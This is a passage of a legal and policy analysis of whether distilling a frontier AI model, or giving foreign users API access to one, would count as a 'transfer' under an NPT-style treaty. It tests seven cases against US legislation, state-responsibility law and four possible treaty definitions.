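Export law applies to distillation mainly as a penalty. Under H.R. 8283, officials would decide whether to put distillers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The president could also freeze their assets. These penalties would limit a developer's future dealings without treating the answers it has already collected as exports. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put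 any company on the list over distillation. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic came closest to treating distillation as an export. The order claimed that access is an export, and the risk of distillation is one possible defence of that claim.

None of these measures treats the American provider as having transferred its model. This is only modest evidence about what counts as a transfer under a treaty, because the measures are meant to protect American companies and punish foreign ones.

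### Whether the student is the same object

The clause forbids transferring a frontier model, but in distillation the foreign developer trains its own model. Whether that model counts as the same one depends partly on how similar the two are.

The first case is a perfect functional copy, a student that answers every request exactly as its teacher would. Its weights differ from the teacher's, but that does not prove that it is a different model. Anyone who has a model's weights can reorder the units inside a layer and rearrange the neighbouring weights to match. Most of the numbers move to new places in the file, but the model computes the same function. The reordered file is still the same model because someone produced it directly from the original weights, which the student's developer never had.

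The nuclear comparison suggests that origin matters more than behaviour. A state that builds an exact duplicate of an American bomb has made a bomb rather than received one. A perfect functional copy of a model, however, would be as useful to its owner as the original weights. If a treaty defined a model by what it can do, an interpreter could reasonably call the copy the same model.

However, similar behaviour is poor evidence of copying. If two unrelated models each answer 90 per cent of a mathematics test correctly, they must both be right on at least 80 per cent of the questions. Shared unusual mistakes are better evidence, but while they show where the student's training data came from, they don't show that the student and teacher are the same model.

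A student that matches its teacher on only one skill is harder to call the same model, though that skill may be the one the treaty's drafters feared. Piyush Sharma, the head of a cybersecurity company, told Johnson that copying the behaviour of a model that can reason about software weaknesses also copies that ability. If a treaty protects general-purpose models, a student that can only find software flaws would not count as a frontier model, and the treaty could miss some military uses. MyJoyOnline, reporting on documents that Reuters reviewed, describes researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army using distillation to train small, specialised models that run locally.

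A few thousand answers are not nearly enough to turn one model into another. Shanghai researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples based on o1's answers, and the result was still a Qwen model, though perhaps a better one.

Negotiators could define transfer to cover only models derived from the original weights, which would exclude all distillation. They could instead define it to cover models that match the original's behaviour in every respect, which would include a perfect copy but very few existing models. A lower threshold, such as a certain level of ability combined with training on the teacher's answers, would cover more students. But that rule would govern how developers may make models, and would not depend on the teacher and student being the same.

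H.R. 8283 takes that approach by referring to "another AI model". A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) also lists the copying of weights separately from systematic querying. In both texts, people who wanted to stop distillation described it directly instead of broadening a term for handing over the model.

### If every answer carries some of the model

If answers can transfer a model to a foreign developer, a provider seems to transfer a little of its model with every answer it sells abroad. Case D would then be a transfer, along with F and G, and the clause would ban all foreign API access. Supporters of the argument therefore need a limit that avoids this result.

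A treaty could count a collection of answers as a transfer only above a certain volume, but honest customers can receive more answers than distillers do. The foreign ministry with a guaranteed 8.6 million answers a day would receive 10,750 in under two minutes and pass the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in less than four days. Any limit high enough to allow the ministry's use would miss most distillation, and lowering it enough to stop the Shanghai project would also stop ordinary business.

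Per-account limits would be easy to evade. Alibaba's alleged campaign used 25,000 accounts over six weeks, averaging about 27 exchanges per account per day. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

A limit based on purpose fits better, since it separates a developer collecting training data from a company using the model to translate letters. H.R. 8283 would let officials infer the purpose from the pattern and timing of requests, a focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule, which together could make a convincing case.

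But a customer's purpose can change. A company might save ten million answers from its customer-service system and decide a year later to train a model on them. The provider had sent all of those answers before anyone intended distillation, so it is difficult to say when the transfer happened.

The remaining option is to count distillation as a transfer only if the student's ability reaches the treaty's threshold. This follows the treaty's aim closely but can produce odd results. Suppose the threshold is a score of 100 on some test. Answers that raise one student's score from 40 to 95 would not count as a transfer, while answers that raise another's from 99 to 101 would. The result could also depend on training the customer does months later, which the provider may know nothing about.

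Limiting the clause by purpose is more workable than limiting it by volume or results, particularly if the provider knows the purpose. But the words "directly, or indirectly" do not refer to any of these, so an interpreter who added such a limit would be writing a new rule to preserve a broad reading of the existing one.

### Taking without the provider's consent

A transfer is something the transferor does. A bank does not transfer its money to a burglar who empties its vault, and the American description of distillation as "stealing" suggests that Case G is similar. If another party accused the United States of breaching the clause, that description would be a useful defence.

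Case G is closer to fraud than to burglary, because the provider's servers send every answer in the normal way, but the provider is mistaken about who is asking and why. A hotel guest who gives her car keys to a thief dressed as a valet hands over the keys, but few people would say she chose to give the thief her car. The provider likewise chooses to sell answers, but not to supply training data to a rival. Deception therefore weakens the claim that the provider transferred anything, but does not completely defeat it.

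The seven cases assume a treaty that makes states answerable for their private developers. Without such a provision, the general law of state responsibility would apply, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in articles it adopted in 2001. Under those articles a private company's conduct is ordinarily its own. It becomes the state's conduct if:

- the law gives the company governmental authority, and it acts in that capacity;
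- the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control;
- the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

The International Court of Justice applied a demanding test of control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court held that this did not make it responsible for their violations. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred.

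By that standard, a provider in Case F that sells training rights for profit acts for itself, even if its government knows about the sale. But if the government issued a licence for the deal, granting that licence would be the state's own act.

The same rules apply to the foreign developer. If a military institute distils a model, its state is responsible, because the armed forces are part of the state. A private laboratory is not part of the state, and a university researcher with military links may not be either. H.R. 8283 would require officials to identify government agencies that gave distillers "material assistance", but under *Nicaragua* such help would not by itself make the distillation the government's act.

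### A duty to prevent

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent an act it did not commit. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had breached its separate duty to prevent it. Serbia had to use the means reasonably available to it once it knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk, but the duty did not require it to succeed.

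The harm is of a different order, but the legal distinction would help in Case G. A duty not to transfer concerns what the provider or its state did, while a duty to prevent transfer would concern whether they took reasonable precautions. Article I of the NPT contains only the duty not to transfer, and its final text left out Egypt's proposal to cover negligence. Courts should therefore hesitate to read a duty to prevent into an AI clause that copied Article I.

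If negotiators added a provision on distillation, it could not require providers to stop it entirely. Hansen cites a New York Times report in which the researcher Lino Le Van calls that "basically impossible". But providers can make distillation harder. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced a measure in October that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which limits their ability to extract the model's reasoning. The reported delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 also suggests that safeguards have some effect.

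Governments also have a role in prevention. Just Security's article on H.R. 8283 explains that American laboratories share little information about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows. The Law Reform Institute, the organisation of the article's author, has asked the competition authorities for guidance. Under a duty to prevent, a government that knew about this obstacle and left it in place would need to justify its inaction, even if every company had behaved well.

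### Permission, disguise and a provider that does nothing

H.R. 8283 excludes any training that the model's owner authorises, so it treats Cases F and G differently. Someone who obtained a dataset by fraud could face sanctions, but the bill would not cover a developer that bought the same dataset under contract.

A non-transfer clause would reverse the ranking. Case F is easier to call a transfer because the provider knows what the answers are for and chooses to supply them. The provider's permission, which excuses the developer in a commercial dispute, is evidence against the provider under a treaty. But the objection that the student is a different object still applies, so Case F fits a ban on assistance much better than a ban on transfer.

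Suppose the provider in Case G discovers the campaign and does nothing. If Alibaba's alleged campaign had proceeded at a steady rate and Anthropic had identified it after ten days, it would have supplied another 22 million answers by leaving the accounts open. Once the provider knows who is collecting the answers and why, continuing to send them is a choice, and the case becomes very close to Case F.

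It is less clear how much the provider must know. A suspicious pattern is not proof, and a provider might reasonably leave some accounts open for a few days to find out who controls them. Leaving them open for months because the customer pays well would be hard to defend. General warnings count for less than knowledge of particular accounts. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a House committee in February that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, but that does not mean it could identify every account involved.

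A provider's knowledge also does not automatically count as its government's. The United States could hardly plead ignorance after its April memorandum and the State Department's warnings, so a duty to prevent would have applied to it from then at the latest. H.R. 8283 as introduced makes information-sharing voluntary, so it would not have required a provider to report a campaign or close an account. However, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) explains that American companies would have to stop dealing with any distiller the government sanctioned.

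### A duty on the recipient

Article II of the NPT fits Case G better than Article I does, because it forbids non-nuclear states even to seek help in making nuclear weapons. A developer that opens thousands of false accounts to collect training data is seeking help to make a model, whether or not the provider knows it is helping. Under a similar rule, nobody would have to show that the provider transferred anything, or that the student and teacher are the same model.

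Article II's ban on manufacture might make distillation irrelevant. If a state may not build a frontier model at all, a finished one breaches the ban however its developer trained it. The ban on seeking assistance would matter earlier, while the student model was still below the threshold.

Article II of the NPT does not bind the five nuclear-weapon states. If an AI treaty copied that article and China were among the states allowed to have frontier models, the copy would not address the dispute that makes distillation a political issue today, because one permitted state could distil another's models without breaching it. To cover this, negotiators would need a separate rule against unauthorised extraction that bound every party.

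China might ask for such a rule to apply to American companies too. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a statement of 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training, and accused Washington of a double standard. Much may depend on whether those models' licences allowed this, since distilling a model with its owner's permission is Case F.

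The very short time between American and Chinese releases, which the ministry also cited against the accusations, is weak evidence because a developer could collect nearly 5 million answers in a week at the average rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign. But the accusers have not published enough to prove their case. Only the developer's training records can show what it did with the answers. A state that accepted a recipient's duty would therefore have to let inspectors see how its laboratories trained their models, which is far more intrusive than checking whether a supplier had sent a file.

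## Definitions a treaty could adopt, tested on the seven cases

Negotiators could avoid many of these disputes by defining "transfer" in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a definition would override the word's ordinary meaning. Privately drafted AI treaties offer no ready-made wording. They were mostly written to stop anyone from building dangerous models, whereas a non-transfer clause assumes that some states already have them.

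### What the published drafts say

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They cite Article I of the NPT as a precedent for their first article, which they call stronger. That article would commit each party not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It does not mention transferring models. The draft defines 20 terms, including "training run" and "AI hardware", but not "transfer".

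The word "transfer" does appear in the clauses on AI chips. A party could sell or transfer chips, or the equipment for making them, only as a new technical body authorised, even within one country. The text on international transfers mentions routing, custody and receipt, so the drafters seem to have had physical movement in mind. They point out in their notes that outsiders could still rent chips in member states over the internet, and they suggest banning that, or API access to models, as a possible further step. So they did not think that a ban on transferring an object covered remote use of it.

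Another article would require developers to give the technical body copies of models from monitored training runs, including the finished model, on request. Any treaty that combined such inspections with the NPT's wording, which bans transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", would need an exception so that its own inspectors could receive those copies.

The draft's limits on training would also miss a lot of distillation. Developers would have to report a training run only if it used more than 10^22 operations, so a developer could train a student with 100 billion weights on nearly 17 billion tokens of a teacher's answers without reporting it.

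None of the first eleven articles of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a web version of the institute's proposal, bans the transfer of a model or its weights. The closest provision, Article VIII, forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. A provider that helped a foreign laboratory develop a banned training method might breach this article, but one that handed over a finished model might not, because a model is a product of research rather than research itself.

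An earlier private draft, for a global cap on the computing power used in training, does include transfer among the acts states must prohibit, along with development, deployment, possession and use. It doesn't define transfer, but this matters less there because models above the cap would be illegal for everyone. With use itself banned, nobody would have to decide whether remote use was a transfer. The same draft lists withdrawing API access as one way to stop a dangerous model from proliferating. Its drafters evidently thought access could contribute to proliferation, but their separate mention of use suggests that they didn't rely on "transfer" to cover it.

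### Definitions in other arms treaties

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines transfer as involving, "in addition to the physical movement" of mines into or out of a country, the transfer of title to and control over them. Its parties have disagreed about whether movement alone is enough, which matters when an ally's mines cross a member's territory. The definition would work badly for AI because a developer that gives a foreign company its weights under a licence normally keeps title to them. If title had to pass, even Case A would not be a transfer.

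The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates trade in conventional weapons, defines transfer in Article 2 with a closed list: "export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering". But the treaty does not define those words, and states have disagreed over whether gifts and loans count. If an AI treaty copied the list, states would argue about the meaning of "export" instead of "transfer", and the American and Chinese governments already disagree about whether API access is an export. A list for AI models should therefore describe acts, such as giving someone a decryption key, rather than legal categories.

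Other parts of the Arms Trade Treaty are more useful. The treaty does not apply when a state moves weapons abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them, a situation that resembles Case B. It also controls exports of parts in a form that allows the recipient to assemble a complete weapon. The same idea would cover a developer that sends its weights in pieces.

### Four definitions and their results

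In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) warns that conditions for relaxing a cap on training are generally less accurate measures of risk when they are easy to verify. Definitions of transfer involve a similar trade-off. Of the four below, the custody definition is the easiest to verify, and the effect definition matches the actual danger most closely.

- Custody: "Transfer" means any act that puts another person in possession of a readable copy of a frontier model's weights, or of anything that completes such a copy.
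- Custody or control: "Transfer" means any act covered by the custody definition, and any act that leaves the developer no longer free and able to stop another person from using the model.
- List of acts: "Transfer" means (a) sending a copy of a frontier model's weights abroad; (b) giving another person a copy, or anything that completes one; (c) installing a copy on another person's machines; (d) publishing the weights; or (e) supplying outputs to another person, knowing that the person will train a general-purpose model on them. It does not include running a copy in the developer's own data centre abroad if the developer stores the decryption keys at home, or any other supply of outputs.
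- Effect: "Transfer" means any act by which another person gains, from a frontier model, an ability listed in an annex that the person would otherwise have lacked.

"Another person" means anyone the treaty forbids from receiving a model. It does not include the treaty's inspectors. The table assumes that the model has a listed ability that the recipient lacks, and that the seal in Case C holds.

| Case | Custody | Custody or control | List of acts | Effect |
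|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights sent to a foreign company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: developer's own data centre abroad | No | No | No, if the keys stay at home | No |
| C: sealed copy on a customer's machines | No | Only if the developer cannot stop it | Yes | Yes |
| D: use through an API | No | Only if the provider gives up the right or ability to stop it | No | Yes |
| E: fine-tuning on the provider's servers | No | Only if the provider gives up the right or ability to stop it | No | Yes |
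| F: distillation with permission | No | No | Yes | Only if the student gains a listed ability |
| G: distillation without permission | No | No | Only once the provider knows | Only if the student gains a listed ability |

Negotiators could keep the words "directly, or indirectly" with any of these definitions. The phrase would then mainly cover transfers through intermediaries, such as a reseller that passes on the weights.

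### Custody

The custody definition allows a sealed copy that works offline indefinitely, because the customer cannot read the weights. It also allows a contract that forbids the provider from ever closing the customer's account. A government could lawfully use either method to give an ally permanent use of a frontier model. The definition also allows distillation, no matter how many of the model's answers are collected.

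The definition forbids some harmless transfers. A foreign university could not receive the weights to test the model's safeguards, although remote access might be enough for that work. A developer's foreign engineers might also count as other people, so letting them work with the weights could be forbidden. The Commerce Department's June order caused this problem at Anthropic. A treaty could avoid it by treating employees who act for the developer as part of the developer.

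Inspectors would mainly have to watch for copies leaving a data centre. A data centre serving only the foreign ministry that receives 8.6 million answers a day would send out about 35 gigabytes of text daily. Copying out a 2-terabyte model over ten days would add 200 gigabytes a day, which ought to be obvious. Over two years, the same copying would add less than 3 gigabytes a day and might look like ordinary variation. Inspectors would also need to check physical security, because network records would not show someone carrying a hard drive out of the building.

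### Custody or control

Adding control to the definition closes the most serious gaps. Providing a sealed offline copy then counts as a transfer because the developer can no longer stop it. The words "free and able" also cover a provider that could physically switch off the model but has promised not to.

A determined government could still use a model extensively without receiving a transfer. A contract that removed the provider's filters and records would stay lawful as long as the provider could end the service. To cover such contracts, negotiators could require the developer to be able to see and refuse particular uses, but many foreign customers would not accept that for confidential work.

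The definition also catches some ordinary business terms, such as a notice period before the provider can close an account. A hospital with an unreliable internet connection might need a sealed copy that runs for a month between renewals. A treaty could allow short notice periods and renewal intervals if the developer could end API access immediately in an emergency. The developer can't stop a sealed copy until its permission expires, so the maximum renewal interval would be especially important.

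An inspector would need to read contracts as well as examine machines. The inspector could choose a customer, ask the provider to suspend that customer's service for a few minutes, and check whether it stopped. For a sealed copy, the inspector would have to visit the customer and confirm that the copy stopped working when its permission expired. Neither test would reveal a secret promise by the provider never to cut the customer off.

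### A list of acts

A list gives developers the most certainty because they can look up an act before doing it, and the answer depends less on contested words such as "control". It is also the easiest way to treat Case F differently from Case D, because drafters can list supplying answers as a transfer only when they are for training. "Outputs" should include token probabilities and grades as well as text.

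The list provides this certainty but covers only what its drafters thought of. Under the wording above, an API contract that the provider can never end is lawful, because the provider supplies only outputs. Negotiators could add such contracts to the list, but developers would look for other omissions.

Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a training threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to add an act to its list. But governments may hesitate to let an official extend a ban, and developers would need time to end contracts that were lawful when they signed them.

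The list bans sealed copies even if they need daily renewal, so a foreign bank could not keep one on its premises, even under strict conditions. It also bans supplying outputs to a university that wants to train a small general-purpose model. Negotiators might exempt student models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. The total would have to include the student model's earlier training, because distillation itself takes so little computing power. However, the provider may not know how much computing power the earlier training used.

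Most of the evidence would be in documents, including shipping records, records of who owns the machines, and licences to train on outputs. Case G would be harder because the provider makes a transfer only if it knows what the customer is doing. Inspectors would have to find out what the provider's security staff had discovered and when they told their managers.

### An effect test

Only the effect definition covers ordinary API use, and only when the customer gains a listed ability, such as finding unknown flaws in power-grid software. Most translation and office work would remain lawful.

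Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model could do, but they chose limits on computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An effect test for transfers is easier to apply in Case A, because the model already exists and testers can examine it. In Cases F and G, however, the student model may not exist when the provider sends its answers.

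The definition allows a developer to send a model's weights to a company that already has all the listed abilities, even if the model would greatly reduce the company's costs. Also, if testers had missed one of the model's abilities, nobody would know that a handover was a transfer until someone discovered that ability, and by then the recipient would have the weights.

This definition would also forbid some useful work. A foreign power company that used the model to find flaws in its own network would gain a listed ability, so the provider would breach the treaty by helping the company defend itself. In Case G, the provider's state could be in breach even though a fraudster had deceived the provider, because the definition depends on the result. Requiring fault would be fairer, but inspectors would then have to prove both what the provider knew and what the recipient gained.

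Proving the gain would be difficult. Inspectors would need to test the recipient's abilities, including those of any unreleased models, before and after the help, and then estimate what it would have achieved alone. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a Chinese company that gained a listed ability from an American model might have developed it independently within a year. The treaty would therefore have to specify how much time the recipient must save before the help counts as a transfer. Both sides could easily produce experts who disagreed about how much time was saved.

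### A separate duty on access

Each of these definitions uses a single word to regulate both holding a model and using it. Negotiators could instead keep "transfer" narrow, with the custody-or-control definition, and deal with access in another article:

> Each party shall require a licence before a developer gives a foreign customer more than a set volume of access to a frontier model, directly or through others, or permits a customer to train a model on the frontier model's outputs. The developer shall check who controls each customer and act on signs of unlicensed training.

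The American rule of November 2026 on remote computing works in a similar way. Whether a chip shipment needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security now depends partly on whether the exporter knows that the receiving data centre will provide "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

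The rule limits remote computing by restricting chips according to the service their owner will provide, so the bureau did not have to declare the service an export or settle what "export" means. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

It also set the licence requirement to start above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores 15,840, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 758 would take about 15 days to perform that many and more than four years to reach 10^26.

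Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, 758 chips could hold about 30 copies of a trillion-weight model if no memory were set aside for calculations. The limit makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but it does not prevent a company that has obtained the weights from running one. A treaty that limits computing power would therefore still need to ban the transfer of weights.

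Some details of the rule would suit a duty on access to models. Because it identifies customers by their headquarters or ultimate parent, a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also adds together the computing power of linked data centres. A treaty could likewise combine accounts under common control, since each of Alibaba's alleged accounts could have passed for an ordinary user's, but together they made about 686,000 exchanges a day.

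The rule also covers data centres that begin to serve restricted customers after receiving their chips, because American rules already count such a change as an in-country transfer. A treaty that defined transfer narrowly could not rely on this, so its access article would have to mention changes of use expressly.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network, are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a threat. A treaty might similarly exempt translation or customer service. The provider would still need a way to check that the customer was not saving the answers as training data.

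Under this combined design, Case A and an offline sealed copy are forbidden transfers. A small customer in Case D needs only an identity check, while the ministry needs a licence. The same volume limit applies to fine-tuning in Case E. In Case F, the provider's government could refuse permission, or allow training only for a small specialised model. In Case G, the provider's state would breach the treaty only if it failed to require proper checks or enforce them. American export law offers a standard for judging what a provider knew. It treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts.

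Some harmful use would still get through. A developer that needed only 10,750 answers could stay below any reasonable volume limit and use a front company to pass the identity check. A single dangerous answer would also fall below the limit, so a treaty concerned with cyber weapons would also need to require filters. Large honest customers would face delays and paperwork, but not a ban. Inspectors could do most of their work at the provider's offices, checking customer records, volumes and licences, and would seldom have to enter a foreign laboratory.

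Treaty drafters have a good reason to treat access more leniently than weights. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction between chips and the equipment for making them. Their draft would presume approval for chip sales between parties but require every member of the governing council to consent to equipment sales. Chips typically last only a few years, whereas a country could use the equipment to build a supply chain and then leave the treaty. Weights are more like the equipment. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement to limit AI. Providers could close every account in the departing state in that time, but nobody could reliably recover weights that it already had.

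The main weakness of a licensing duty is that a government eager to sell AI services could approve every application. Civilian nuclear trade under the NPT carries a similar risk, but international inspectors check what the buyer does with the material. An access article would need at least shared grounds for refusing a licence and a requirement to report large licences to the other parties.

A separate article on foreign access would also make "transfer" easier to interpret, because it would be hard to argue that one article bans all such access when another sets out how to license it. If negotiators could not agree on the terms of access, they could at least state that the ban on transfer does not cover access. Leaving this open would encourage each government to apply its own export law, and American and Chinese law conflict on this point.
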